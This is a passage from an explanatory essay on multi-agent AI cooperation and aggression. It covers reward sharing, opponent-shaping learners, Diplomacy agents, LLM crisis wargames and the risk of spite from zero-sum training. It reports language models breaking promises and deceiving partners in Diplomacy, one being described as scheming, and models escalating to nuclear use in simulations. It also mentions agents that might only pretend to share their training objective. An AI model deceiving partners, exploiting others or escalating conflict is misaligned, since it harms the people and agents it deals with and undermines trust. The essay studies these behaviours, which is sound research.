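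The approaches therefore differ in how much control they require:

| Approach | What it changes | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward, guilt or altruistic target | The agents' own objectives | Control over the training of nearly every agent |
| Payments | The recipient's incentives | A payer with something to offer, and a recipient that responds |
| Contracts | The signatories' payoffs | Everyone's consent and an enforcer |
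| Sanctions | The consequences of an attack | Enough players willing to bear the cost of punishing |

A company that trains a fleet of robots can give them a team reward. If the agents belong to rival owners, each owner has a reason to keep its own agent selfish while the others share rewards, so changing the game is more promising than changing the agents. Contracts don't fully solve this problem in larger groups, because a player may prefer not to sign and to benefit from the restraint of those who do.

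### Newer experiments

In a small payoff table, the necessary amount of sharing follows from arithmetic. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated it for grid worlds with seven agents. They first trained selfish agents, adding players one at a time. In the commons game, groups of up to four did well, but the harvest collapsed with five or more. They then increased sharing in steps and looked for the point at which these selfish agents became cooperative. Each agent divided the shared part of its reward equally among the other six:

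| Reward given away | Value of own apple relative to another agent's | Total reward, commons game | Total reward, Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 3 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 71% | 2.5 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 75% | 2 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 78% | 1.67 | 524 | 4,289 |

The estimated threshold is between 67% and 71% in the commons game and between 71% and 75% in Cleanup. Even an agent that gives away 71% of its reward still values its own apple two and a half times as much as any one neighbour's. Under a full team reward it would value them equally, but agents with that reward did worse than agents at the threshold.

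The estimates are rough because they rest on five training runs per game and an unusually loose statistical test. With the common 5% cut-off, the Cleanup threshold would be one step lower. Agents that had previously only played alone needed slightly less reward sharing to learn to cooperate, but they learned more slowly. The totals measure how much agents held back from harvesting, not how often they attacked.

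Sharing rewards didn't help in a third game, in which agents choose between mushrooms that feed only the eater and mushrooms that feed everyone. The generous choice is in each agent's own long-term interest, because eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow. Agents trained without the gradual build-up of players failed to discover this. Poor cooperation can therefore be a learning problem, which changing whose results agents are rewarded for won't fix.

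Fixed payments have a different weakness: they stop working when the game's rewards change size. In one earlier method, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma requires agents to exchange tokens worth at least 1 point. If all payoffs grow fivefold, the tokens must be worth at least 5. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called DRIVE that adjusts automatically. An agent doing at least as well as it expected reports its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported reward, and both use the difference to correct their rewards. If a defector earns 4 from a victim whose average reward is 0, the victim replies with −4. The defector adds this to its reward and the victim subtracts it, which leaves the defector with 0 and the victim with 4. The two have swapped results,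 as they would if $s$ were 1.

Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a version of Harvest with 12 agents, and a coin game for two or four players. The coin game measures aggression clearly, because an agent that takes a coin of another player's colour gains 1 point and that player loses 2. They ran each method 20 times while rewards grew to five times their original size, shrank to about 2% of it, jumped in steps, or rose and fell in waves. DRIVE's agents kept cooperating when rewards grew, shrank or jumped, and they recovered quickly from dips when rewards moved in waves. The fixed-token method usually got much worse, although it had matched DRIVE when rewards stayed constant. Yang and colleagues' method maintained its performance in the four-player coin game but not in the other tests.

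Inequity aversion failed in the Prisoner's Dilemma even before the rewards changed. Altmann and colleagues used the weights from the 2018 study, which set guilt at only 0.05. That is far too low to remove the temptation to defect in a plain payoff table. The same weight has more effect in the apple games, where the penalty applies at every step while the agents' past rewards, with older ones counting for less, remain unequal.

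Proportional sharing would also still work under these changes, since multiplying every payoff by the same number doesn't change its threshold. Altmann and colleagues didn't include it in their comparison. DRIVE also depends on honest reports, and they acknowledge that an agent sending false replies could impose undeserved penalties on others.

Caftory and colleagues use a neural network to learn the shared reward. They first score whole episodes by a measure such as the total harvest, how equally the agents divided it, or the peace metric from the original commons study. They then train the network on pairs of episodes to assign rewards to individual actions so that the better episode gets the higher sum. Each agent trains on the rewards the network predicts for what that agent sees and does.

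In Harvest, agents trained this way stopped over-harvesting, while the selfish PPO agents kept doing it. One version of the network learned to give less reward for eating an isolated apple than for eating one with four neighbours, although nobody had programmed that rule. In the other version, equality declined when the researchers scored only the total harvest. Scoring harvest and equality together kept equality high, and adding peace to the harvest score made the agents more peaceful without reducing the harvest.

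This is fairly direct evidence that a designer can reduce aggression by including peace in the objective. It comes from five runs per objective in one game, with a formula in place of human judges. The main comparison is with selfish agents, so it is unclear how much better the learned reward is than an ordinary team reward.

### Who counts

In all these experiments, every player belongs to the group that shares results. When some players are outside the group, sharing can make attacks on them more effective. In the earlier example of three Diplomacy powers, A and B have agreed to attack C, but each is tempted to betray the other. If A and B give each other's results a weight above about 29%, keeping the agreement becomes the dominant strategy for both. This ends the aggression between them but makes their joint attack on C dependable, which is the worst outcome for C.

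People outside the game can also lose. If each firm in the earlier duopoly learns to value the other's profit as much as its own, the two act as a cartel. Each produces 1/4 instead of 1/3, and the price rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Each firm's profit rises from 1/9 to 1/8, but buyers' surplus falls from 2/9 to 1/8, so the combined total for firms and buyers falls by 5/72.

Sharing rewards equally among all players isn't always the most efficient way to encourage cooperation, however. Willis and colleagues describe a three-player game in which the players form a circle and each can help only the next. With equal sharing, each player must give away more than 40% of its reward to make cooperation the dominant strategy. If each shares only with the player able to help it, a little over 25% is enough. The designer has to know who affects whom, and the sharing gives agents no incentive to avoid harming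 anyone whose losses the designer leaves out.

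## What the scoring rule leaves open: learning method, opponents and prior training

A scoring rule sets what counts, whose results enter the score, who wins and when play ends. Agents under the same rule can still behave differently, depending on how they learn, which opponents they face while learning and, for language models, what they learned before the game began.

### One rule, many equilibria

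Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, use a Prisoner's Dilemma in which no payoff is above zero:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Defect | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Suppose two players repeat this game with no known end. Each gets −2 per round if both always defect, and −1 if both play tit for tat. Neither player can gain by changing its policy alone when both always defect, and the same is true of tit for tat as long as the players care enough about the future.

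The game has infinitely many other equilibria. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any average payoffs that some pattern of play produces, as long as each player gets more than the others could hold it down to. Here a player can guarantee itself −2 by always defecting, so patient players can sustain any achievable pair of averages with both above −2.

An equilibrium can also be unfair. Suppose players A and B both cooperate for two rounds, then A defects while B cooperates, and the pattern repeats. A averages −0.67 per round and B averages −1.67. B accepts this because A will defect forever if B breaks the pattern, which would leave B with −2 per round. This is an equilibrium at discount factors above about 0.83, and Foerster and colleagues used 0.96.

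The scoring rule therefore rules out some outcomes but still allows peace, permanent conflict and steady exploitation. The same was true of Welfare Diplomacy, where disarming at once and staying armed until the last winter could both be equilibria.

### Learners that anticipate other learners

Ordinary learners usually end up defecting in this game, and its payoffs make the reason easy to work out. Cooperating always costs a player 1 point and always gives the other player 2. Suppose A cooperates with probability $p$ after B has cooperated and with probability $q$ after B has defected. If B cooperates now, it loses 1 point and expects to gain $2(p-q)$ in the next round. At a discount factor of 0.96, cooperating pays for B when

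$$2 \times 0.96 \times (p - q) > 1, \quad \text{or} \quad p - q > 0.52$$

Agents that start with random policies rarely reciprocate that strongly. Each agent loses more reward by cooperating than it gets back, so it learns to cooperate less. Like the agents in Gathering, it also doesn't account for its effect on what the other agent learns. Foerster and colleagues call such agents naive learners.

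Their own method, LOLA, takes the other agent's learning into account. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ their expected returns. A naive learner adjusts $\theta_1$ to raise $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$. A LOLA agent tries to raise its return after the other's next learning step:

$$V_1(\theta_1,\ \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2), \qquad \Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2)$$

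where $\eta$ is the size of that step. The step depends on $\theta_1$, so the agent can change what the other learns by changing its own policy. With $\delta$ as its own step size, the agent's update is

$$\delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1 + \delta\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1)^{T}\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2$$

The first term is ordinary learning. The second is the agent's gain from a change in the other's policy, multiplied by the agent's influence over that change. In the dilemma, A gains when B cooperates, and a larger $p - q$ moves B towards cooperating, so the second term favours reciprocity.

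Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs of naive agents and 50 pairs of LOLA agents. The naive pairs averaged −1.98 per round, almost the score for constant defection, while the LOLA pairs averaged −1.06. They report that LOLA agents played tit for tat 81.0% of the time and naive agents 20.8%. The rewards are a better guide to how much the pairs cooperated, because if a fifth of the naive pairs had cooperated throughout, their average would have been about −1.8. When agents had to estimate the formula from samples of play, the LOLA average fell to −1.17.

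In a separate test, they paired the two kinds of learner with each other:

| Reward per round | Against a naive learner | Against a LOLA learner |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA learner | −1.28 | −1.04 |

Switching to LOLA raised an agent's reward against either opponent. A more elaborate learner that assumed its opponent was using LOLA gained nothing further, scoring −1.17 against a LOLA agent.

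The coin game described in the previous section measures aggression more directly than a payoff table does. Naive learners picked up coins of both colours indiscriminately. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, and this fell to about 60% when they had to infer the other agent's policy from its moves. Changing the learning method therefore reduced aggression while the reward stayed the same.

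### Exploitation and its limits

LOLA has weaknesses, according to *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025). It assumes that the agent knows how its opponent learns, and it considers only the immediate effect on that learning. *COLA* (2022) calls LOLA agents "arrogant" because each expects to shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped. Its method aims to make the two agents' assumptions consistent. Other methods, including M-FOS, treat the opponent's whole course of learning as one long game and learn how to influence it.

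An agent that can influence a learner can also exploit it. Suppose A sets $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0$ in the example above. B's best reply is to cooperate every time, which earns it −1.8 per round instead of the −2 from mutual defection. A earns −0.6 per round with this strategy, which game theorists call extortion.

The newest of these methods, DUOS, learned to behave in much this way. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to produce the learning rule itself. DUOS uses only its own payoff table and the moves and rewards it observes. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a naive learner, both sides began by cooperating in about half the rounds. By the end of 50 matches, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. When the researchers replayed the matches with DUOS using its final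 policy from the start, the naive learner cooperated only 14.1% of the time, so the naive learner's earlier cooperation depended on how DUOS changed its play during the matches.

Two copies of DUOS cooperated in 99.8% of their final rounds, but the learning method may not have produced this alone, because the reward differed too. During training, Lee and colleagues credited DUOS with its own result when it played other opponents, but with the average of both players' results when it played a copy of itself. That average is reward sharing with equal weights, which encourages cooperation by itself.

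Methods for influencing opponents can also make conflicts worse. M-FOS and another method, SHAPER, had trained only against naive learners, and in Chicken they did not give way. DUOS didn't yield to them either, so the agents mostly crashed. M-FOS and SHAPER also had the two lowest scores in Chicken when they played copies of themselves.

### Varied partners

Ordinary learners can learn to cooperate without a special formula if they train with varied partners. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents that could remember all 100 rounds of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against simple fixed strategies drawn at random, without being told which kind of partner it had. These agents learned to cooperate with each other, while agents that trained only with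 another learner ended up defecting against each other.

Weis and colleagues explain the result in three steps and tested each one:

1. Varied partners teach an agent to work out what its current partner is doing and to adapt during the game.
2. An agent that adapts in this way is open to extortion. When the researchers froze one and trained a new agent against it, the new agent learned to take the larger share.
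3. When two extorting agents train against each other, each makes cooperation the other's better reply, so both learn to cooperate more.

The strongest support comes from a version in which agents were told at the start of each game who their partner was. They had the same mixture of partners and the same payoffs, but they no longer needed to adapt during the game, and they ended up defecting. Weis and colleagues suggest that language models, which also adapt to what they read, might learn to cooperate in the same way, though their own experiments used small networks and a game with only two moves.

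In the apple games, network size also changed how often agents attacked in Gathering, and a change of algorithm stopped agents from recovering in Harvest. It is therefore hard to predict behaviour from a scoring rule without knowing how the agents will learn and with whom.

### Self-play and human conventions

Partners matter more in seven-player Diplomacy because agents need allies. In a balanced two-player zero-sum game, by contrast, an agent that plays an equilibrium strategy will not lose on average against any opponent, so self-play can prepare it for unfamiliar opponents. Bakhtin and colleagues showed this in 2021 with DORA, their agent trained without human games. DORA scored 87% over 26 games against top human players in a version of Diplomacy with only France and Austria.

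The seven-player game does not have this protection. The table shows average scores when one agent played six copies of another. Equal performance would give a score of 14.3%. SearchBot is the earlier agent that builds on human play.

| One agent | Six opponents | Its average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
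| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

The most informative comparison is between the two DORA runs, which used the same scoring rule and training method and differed only in their random starting points. Each did badly among copies of the other, probably because allies have to coordinate exactly. If two powers attack a province together, one has to move in while the other supports that particular move. Either power can take either role, but the attack fails if both move or both support. Agents that learn together settle on one arrangement, which an outsider doesn't know.

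A year later, Bakhtin and colleagues tied self-play to human habits in Diplodocus. When planning a turn, each simulated player maximises

$$u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the player's policy, $\pi_{-i}$ the other players' policies and $u_i$ the expected score. The policy $\tau_i$ imitates people, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the player departs from it, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for departing. At $\lambda = 0$ the player maximizes only its expected score, and at a very high $\lambda$ it imitates people. The planner draws $\lambda$ at random from a range to prepare for several kinds of player, but Diplodocus chooses its own moves with a low value. The penalty affects how an agent plays but leaves the sum-of-squares rule for scoring positions unchanged.

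The researchers then ran 200 games, each with one agent and six people who didn't know which player was the agent. Each of four agents played 50 games:

| Agent | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot, trained to beat an imitation of human play | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

The margins of error are too wide to rank the top three, but DORA clearly did worse.

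Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which agent was which. One said that DORA had a habit of "attacking too many people at once" and ignored that its victims would turn against it. Another said that it started fights it should have avoided. The third thought that it failed to allow for vindictiveness and expected others always to make their best move. DORA had trained only with copies of itself, so it had no chance to learn how people respond to being attacked.

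This suggests that human conventions can restrain an agent under an unchanged scoring rule, but the evidence is expert opinion. Bakhtin and colleagues didn't count attacks, and the experts didn't always agree. One of them also accused Diplodocus-High of trying to fight "the entire world" in some games, and another found Diplodocus-Low too aggressive for tournament play.

### Language models in Diplomacy

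Language models receive the scoring rule as an instruction and interpret it using habits from their earlier training. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) found that models and people negotiate differently, and that further training on human games brings models closer to human tactics.

Duffy and colleagues used three versions of an aggressive prompt to get Mistral-Small to hold fewer of its units. In the first, they told the model to support its own attacks before anyone else's. In the second, they called nearly every hold a wasted turn, and in the third, they claimed that holding never wins and called the player's units conquistadors. The wording also affected how often a model won. Devstral-Small, another small model, won 3 of 10 games as France with the original prompt and 9 of 10 with the third version.

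Diplomacy rewards conquest, so the small models had been playing badly by holding so often, and their results improved when the aggressive wording brought them closer to what the score already rewarded. An agent trained on the score might have learned to play this way without the wording. Duffy and colleagues' standard prompt wasn't neutral, since it already told players to "expand aggressively" and avoid passive holds.

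Models also behaved differently under the same rules. Duffy and colleagues used a program that classifies emotion in text to measure hostile language in 20 games per model. Qwen3 grew more hostile as the game went on, while Kimi-K2's hostility started high and levelled off. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral-Small stayed mild throughout.

The researchers then had GPT-4o identify promises in eight games per model and judge whether the player's next orders kept them. The models broke these shares of each kind of promise:

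| | Stay neutral | Not attack, or defend | Join an attack | Support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4% | 18.9% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Mistral-Small | 23.2% | 28.7% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3 | 25.3% | 34.1% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 29.9% | 49.3% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Overall, Gemini broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%. Part of the gap could come from what they promised, because nearly half of Kimi-K2's promises were to join attacks, and every model often broke those. But if Kimi-K2 had made the same mix of promises as Gemini, it would still have broken about 48% of them, based on its rates in the table.

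The first two columns are the most informative about aggression. The last column is harder to interpret because breaking a promise to join an attack may make the game more peaceful, whereas breaking a non-aggression pact usually harms the partner. The judge also counted a failure to act as a broken promise, and small models often get support orders wrong, so some of these betrayals were probably mistakes.

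Kimi-K2 also seemed to adjust to its opponents. As France, it threatened an Italy played by Devstral-Small with war, got the concessions it demanded and invaded anyway. As Turkey, it gave up Constantinople to a Russia played by OpenAI's stronger o3, although it could have defended the city, and kept seeking Russia's goodwill while losing the rest of its territory. Kimi-K2's position changed along with its opponent, so we can't tell from these games whether it was responding to o3's strength.

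Every's *AI Diplomacy*, a 2025 account of the same project, describes o3 as scheming and Claude as often preferring peace to victory. The scoring rule doesn't easily explain Claude's preference, because a player can win only by conquest.

### Objectives or training text?

Rivera and colleagues' 2024 study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, tested five models, now several generations old, in simulated crises. All of them escalated to some degree, even in a scenario that began without a conflict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, which lacked the later training that makes a model a safer assistant, chose the most severe actions much more often than the others. The researchers used the escalation score only to measure behavior, so the models were not escalating to earn points.

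The partial replication, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, substantially reduced escalation in the same wargame with two simple, non-technical changes, so the original result was not a fixed property of the models.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute language models' escalation to the text they learn from. They argue that this text contains a lot about deterrence and coercion, and relatively little about how crises calm down. A model that continues a crisis story in the most familiar way will then tend to escalate.

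League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, propose that the game's objectives are responsible instead. They put two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, in a militarised crisis over a border and ran three versions a few times each:

| Version | Red's objective | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First | Sets its own agenda | No war, but some nuclear demonstrations |
| Second, with new tactical nuclear weapons for Red | Sets its own agenda | No war and no demonstrations |
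| Third | Resolve the dispute on its own terms | Nuclear use |

They contrast this restraint with Payne's crisis games, where nuclear use was nearly universal, but concede that they had too few runs to separate the two explanations. Their set-up differed from Payne's in at least two ways. His players had specified goals and chose from a menu of actions, while theirs could write any move they liked.

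The menu can't explain the change within League and Dawson's experiment, because players wrote their own moves in all three versions. Chance could explain it, or Red might have needed both the new weapons and the new goal to change its behavior. The goal's wording may also have had an effect of its own, because "on its terms" suggests that compromise counts as failure.

League and Dawson hypothesize that escalation depends on objectives, "not model disposition". Ruling out disposition goes too far as a general claim. In Chupilkin's baseline games, for example, GPT-5 nearly always went to war and Claude Sonnet never did, under identical instructions. Panda and Reddie's explanation isn't sufficient alone either, since League and Dawson's models had presumably been trained on plenty of text about deterrence and still found ways out of the crisis.

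The two explanations are also compatible. A model told to settle a dispute on its own terms may turn to coercion because people with that goal tend to do so in the stories it was trained on. In that case, removing either the goal or the bias in the text might prevent the escalation.

### An experiment that could separate them

A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of several factors, could distinguish these possibilities. The crisis would stay the same while researchers varied three things independently:

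- **Objective:** Red either sets its own agenda or must resolve the dispute on its terms.
- **Action menu:** Red either chooses from a ladder like Payne's or writes its own moves.
- **Model:** one of four language models plays Red.

This gives 16 combinations. Playing 20 games of each would take 320 games, as many as Chupilkin ran. Each model would play 40 games under each objective, enough to detect a rise in nuclear use from 30% to 60% nearly 80% of the time.

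The explanations predict different patterns. These invented rates of nuclear use show what each would look like in its simplest form:

| What drives escalation | Own agenda, free moves | Own agenda, menu | Must settle, free moves | Must settle, menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 10% | 10% | 80% | 80% |
| Menu | 10% | 80% | 10% | 80% |
| Objective and menu together | 10% | 10% | 10% | 80% |
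| Model, for a cautious one | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Model, for an aggressive one | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

League and Dawson tested only the two kinds of game with free moves, while Payne's games most resemble the last column. Their first two versions therefore differ from his games in both the objective and the use of a menu. A menu could affect play by itself because it lists nuclear options that a player writing its own moves might never consider.

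The same model should play Blue throughout, with the same instructions, because Red's behaviour also depends on its opponent. Researchers should word each objective in several equally neutral ways, since Pal and colleagues found that one redundant sentence could change how models played. People who don't know Red's objective should rate all the moves on one scale of severity, so that written moves can be compared with menu choices.

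Even this experiment would show only whether models differ, not whether their training text is the reason. To test Panda and Reddie's claim, researchers would need to further train two copies of a single model, one on accounts of crises that escalated and the other on accounts of crises that ended in a settlement. Li and colleagues succeeded in changing how models negotiate, which suggests that this is feasible. If the two copies then behaved differently under the same objective and menu, the training text would be at least part of the cause.

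## Whether learned aggression carries over outside the game

An agent that learned to attack in one game may later play another, or leave games behind to do something like negotiating contracts. Three explanations could fit the same record of attacks, and they predict different behaviour after the move:

- The agent attacks because attacking pays under the current scoring rule.
- The agent has a habit of attacking, which persists when the payoff changes.
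- The agent has become spiteful and wants others to lose, even when it gains nothing from their loss.

### From a zero-sum game to a general-sum one

Suppose two agents gather apples and either can strike the other, in which case the striker loses 1 apple and the victim loses 3. One agent trains in a zero-sum version, where its score is its lead over its rival. Each strike raises that score by 2, so the agent learns to strike often. Experimenters then move it to a general-sum version, where its score is the number of apples it has, so each strike lowers its score by 1.

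An agent that attacked only for points would stop once attacks no longer earned any. If it keeps striking, the cause could be habit or spite, and experimenters need more tests to tell which. They could make strikes harmless to the rival, or give the agent an unfamiliar way to do harm, such as a button that destroys the rival's apples at a small loss to the agent.

| Test in the general-sum game | Attacks because it pays | Habit | Spite |
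|---|---|---|---|
| A strike costs the agent 1 apple and the rival 3 | Stops striking | Keeps striking | Keeps striking if it values the harm enough |
| A strike costs the agent 1 apple and the rival nothing | Doesn't strike | Keeps striking | Stops striking |
| A new button harms the rival for a small fee | Ignores it | Ignores it | Presses it |

Varying the number of apples an agent gives up to strike would also show how strong its spite is. If the agent values an outcome at $r_i - \lambda r_j$, it will strike as long as it gives up fewer than $3\lambda$ apples. An agent that stops striking when it would have to give up more than 1.5 apples has a $\lambda$ of 0.5. Relative scoring uses the same formula, but here $\lambda$ describes the agent's preferences, not the designer's reward.

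An agent could also attack out of fear or error instead of spite. It may strike first because it expects an attack, so these tests should use a rival that it knows can't attack. It may also wrongly believe that hurting its rival still raises its own score. With a language model, experimenters can check this by asking it to predict its score after an attack.

The agent must also have a way to learn that the rules have changed. The defectors that Leibo and colleagues moved from scarce apples to more plentiful ones may have kept shooting only because they had stopped learning and couldn't observe the scoring rule. Further training would let agents learn about the change, but it would also penalise strikes whatever their cause, so it might suppress spite before anyone detected it.

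Language models can read the rules of a new game, but they don't always act on them. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a habit of cooperating. Three larger models did so in essentially every Prisoner's Dilemma when the moves were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", although defecting scores higher.

AIs at the other extreme pursue whatever earns a high score. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, a speculative analysis, argues that a little training on a new target, or perhaps just a description of it, could redirect them. Such an agent should stop attacking soon after attacks stop raising its score, but it would start again as soon as they raised it again.

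### Four routes to spite

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, consider how training might produce a spiteful agent. They define spite to include a general wish to harm others, vengefulness towards wrongdoers and hostility to a particular group. They worry about spite partly because it makes destructive conflict more attractive to an agent.

In an invented example, two sides can divide 100 units peacefully or fight for all of them. Each has an even chance of winning and loses 20 units by fighting, so each expects 30 from a war. If both care only about their own share, they both prefer any split that gives each side more than 30 to war. If each also subtracts half of the other's result from its own, each insists on at least about 43. If each subtracts all of it ($\lambda = 1$), both sides will accept only an even split.

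Macé and colleagues describe four ways that training could select for spite.

**Commitment.** In Chicken, a player with $\lambda$ above 1/4 would rather crash than give way. An opponent who knows this does best by giving way, so the spiteful player gets 4 points and the opponent gets 1. Training that rewards only a player's own points could therefore favour spite. But spite helps a player only if opponents can tell that the player is spiteful, and two spiteful players crash and get nothing.

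If developers keep whichever agent scores highest, as in ranked tournaments, an agent can improve its chance of selection by harming the others, and it might come to value the harm itself as a proxy for reward. Macé and colleagues also think that training on many zero-sum games could create pressure towards spite. This case seems weaker, because an agent that wants to win a two-player zero-sum game should play identically to one that wants its rival to lose. The reward therefore allows spite but doesn't favour it. Selecting the top scorer in a general-sum game does favour spite, for the same reason that relative scoring rewards harm that also lowers the agent's own score.

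An agent trained to copy people may learn to take revenge as they do. Macé and colleagues cite evidence that people in economic games take revenge on partners they know they won't meet again. Negotiators also tend to overestimate how much one side's gain is the other's loss, and an agent could learn that mistake too.

Punishment learned in a game may generalise badly outside it. Suppose training ends with agents that cooperate because each would punish a defection forever, as in grim trigger. Nobody defects, so nobody carries out the punishment, and training never corrects it for being too harsh. Outside training, one of these agents might respond to a small offence with enormous retaliation. A simple desire to hurt defectors may also be easier to learn than a calculation of how much punishment will deter them.

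### Proposed remedies and their weak points

Some of the remedies that Macé and colleagues propose change what training rewards. Developers could select agents on absolute performance instead of performance relative to others, reward them partly for benefiting others, and search for situations that provoke spiteful behaviour and penalise it there. Developers could also change the training material by replacing zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills, removing games like Chicken, and filtering vengeful examples out of human data.

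They make an exception for zero-sum methods that serve safety, such as debate, in which AIs argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. They also want agents to be able to punish uncooperative behaviour, which makes spite harder to detect because an act of retaliation could be meant to deter or to hurt. They acknowledge that there are no good tests yet to distinguish the two. Developers would also need evidence that the remedies don't make their systems much less capable.

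Macé and colleagues expect these remedies to matter most if developers fail to give an AI the goals they intended. It is unclear whether developers could still influence its goals in that case. That depends partly on how much early training affects the final result (path dependence).

If path dependence is high, an agent first learns rough motives, such as harming others in certain circumstances, which later develop into a fixed goal. Removing rewards for harm would then help only if researchers could predict both the early motives and the goal they lead to. If path dependence is low, the result depends on the training objective and on which solutions neural networks tend to find. A less competitive objective might help, but not if networks tend to become agents that only pretend to share it.

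The remedies could also backfire by making an AI that shares human values easier to exploit. If its competitors know it isn't spiteful, they may offer it worse deals. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small because competitors may not be able to observe an AI's preferences, or may already have committed to a strategy. They think reducing spite is moderately more likely to do good than harm.

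This reassurance also weakens part of the case that training could produce spite. If others can't observe an AI's preferences, spite doesn't work as a commitment device, so training is less likely to produce it by that route. The reassurance and the argument could both still hold if agents can observe each other's preferences better during training than afterward, as copies of one model might. The other three routes don't depend on anyone observing the spite.

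*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) similarly warns that competitive training could select for undesirable dispositions. These are arguments about what could happen, and testing them requires evidence from models that have had such training.

### Language models after zero-sum self-play

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on three zero-sum games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn Poker (a simple form of poker) and a negotiation game. The same model played both sides and was scored only on wins, losses and draws. One small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, raised its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 34.0% to 44.5% without training on any of them.

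Some reasoning patterns carried over from games to maths problems. Liu and colleagues used another language model to look for these patterns in both. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the maths solutions. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the maths solutions. The main results include no test of whether the trained models were less cooperative or more hostile.

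A model's reasoning ability can't replace a test of whether its learned aggression carries over outside the game. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models across 38 games. The models behaved similarly in competitive games, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and capability benchmarks didn't predict the differences.

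*MARSHAL*, a successor to SPIRAL, comes closer to measuring cooperation. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B by self-play and tested it on Mini Hanabi, a card game in which two partners share a score and each sees only the other's cards. They also ran the models in AutoGen, a system in which agents work together to answer maths and general questions.

| Games used in training | Mini Hanabi score (out of 4) | Average accuracy in AutoGen |
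|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | 79.1% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2.02 | 80.2% |
| Kuhn Poker | 1.80 | 81.5% |
| Tic-tac-toe and Kuhn Poker | 0.98 | 80.3% |
| Both of these and Mini Hanabi | 2.17 | 82.2% |

Training on either competitive game alone raised the model's score in the cooperative game Mini Hanabi, which counts against the idea that zero-sum training generally damages cooperation. Training on both games lowered the score below the untrained model's. There is no obvious reason why two games that each helped would do harm together, and the drop may be due to chance in training.

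The low score isn't evidence of hostility either, because a model can score badly just by writing responses that are too long. The tic-tac-toe model lost 9.6% of its Mini Hanabi games this way. When Yuan and colleagues removed the penalty for long responses from its training, that share rose to 20.4% and its average score fell from 2.02 to 1.53.

In AutoGen, every kind of game training gave slightly better results than none. Adding the cooperative game helped further, but even the models trained only on competitive games were no worse as team members than the original model. These tests measured competence at a shared task. They gave the models no opportunity to gain by hurting a partner, and Yuan and colleagues didn't check whether any bad moves were deliberate.

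Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) had already built most of the setup that the thought experiment needs in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*. They trained GPT-3.5 on a game in which two players negotiate over books, hats and balls that they value differently. If they don't agree, both get zero. Depending on the version of the game, a player's reward was its own points plus the other's, its own points alone, or its own points minus the other's.

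The models trained on the first two rewards improved greatly, including in games with people. The model rewarded only for its own points reached agreement in 76.5% of its games with people, up from 13.3% before training. Models trained on the difference in points learned to agree with copies of themselves, but they didn't improve against GPT-4, and in preliminary tests they routinely failed to reach agreement with people.

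The scoring rule offers a simpler explanation for this than learned hostility. When only the difference between the players' points counts, failing to agree scores zero, the same as an equal deal and better than any deal that leaves the player behind, so refusing is reasonable. A model may also fail to agree because it negotiates badly. To test for learned hostility, researchers could tell the competitive model that only its own points now count and see whether it still turns down profitable deals. Liao and colleagues didn't switch any model from one reward to another.

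No one seems to have published a study that measures hostility in language models after zero-sum self-play, so it is unclear whether this training makes them spiteful.

### Training to win customers, votes and attention

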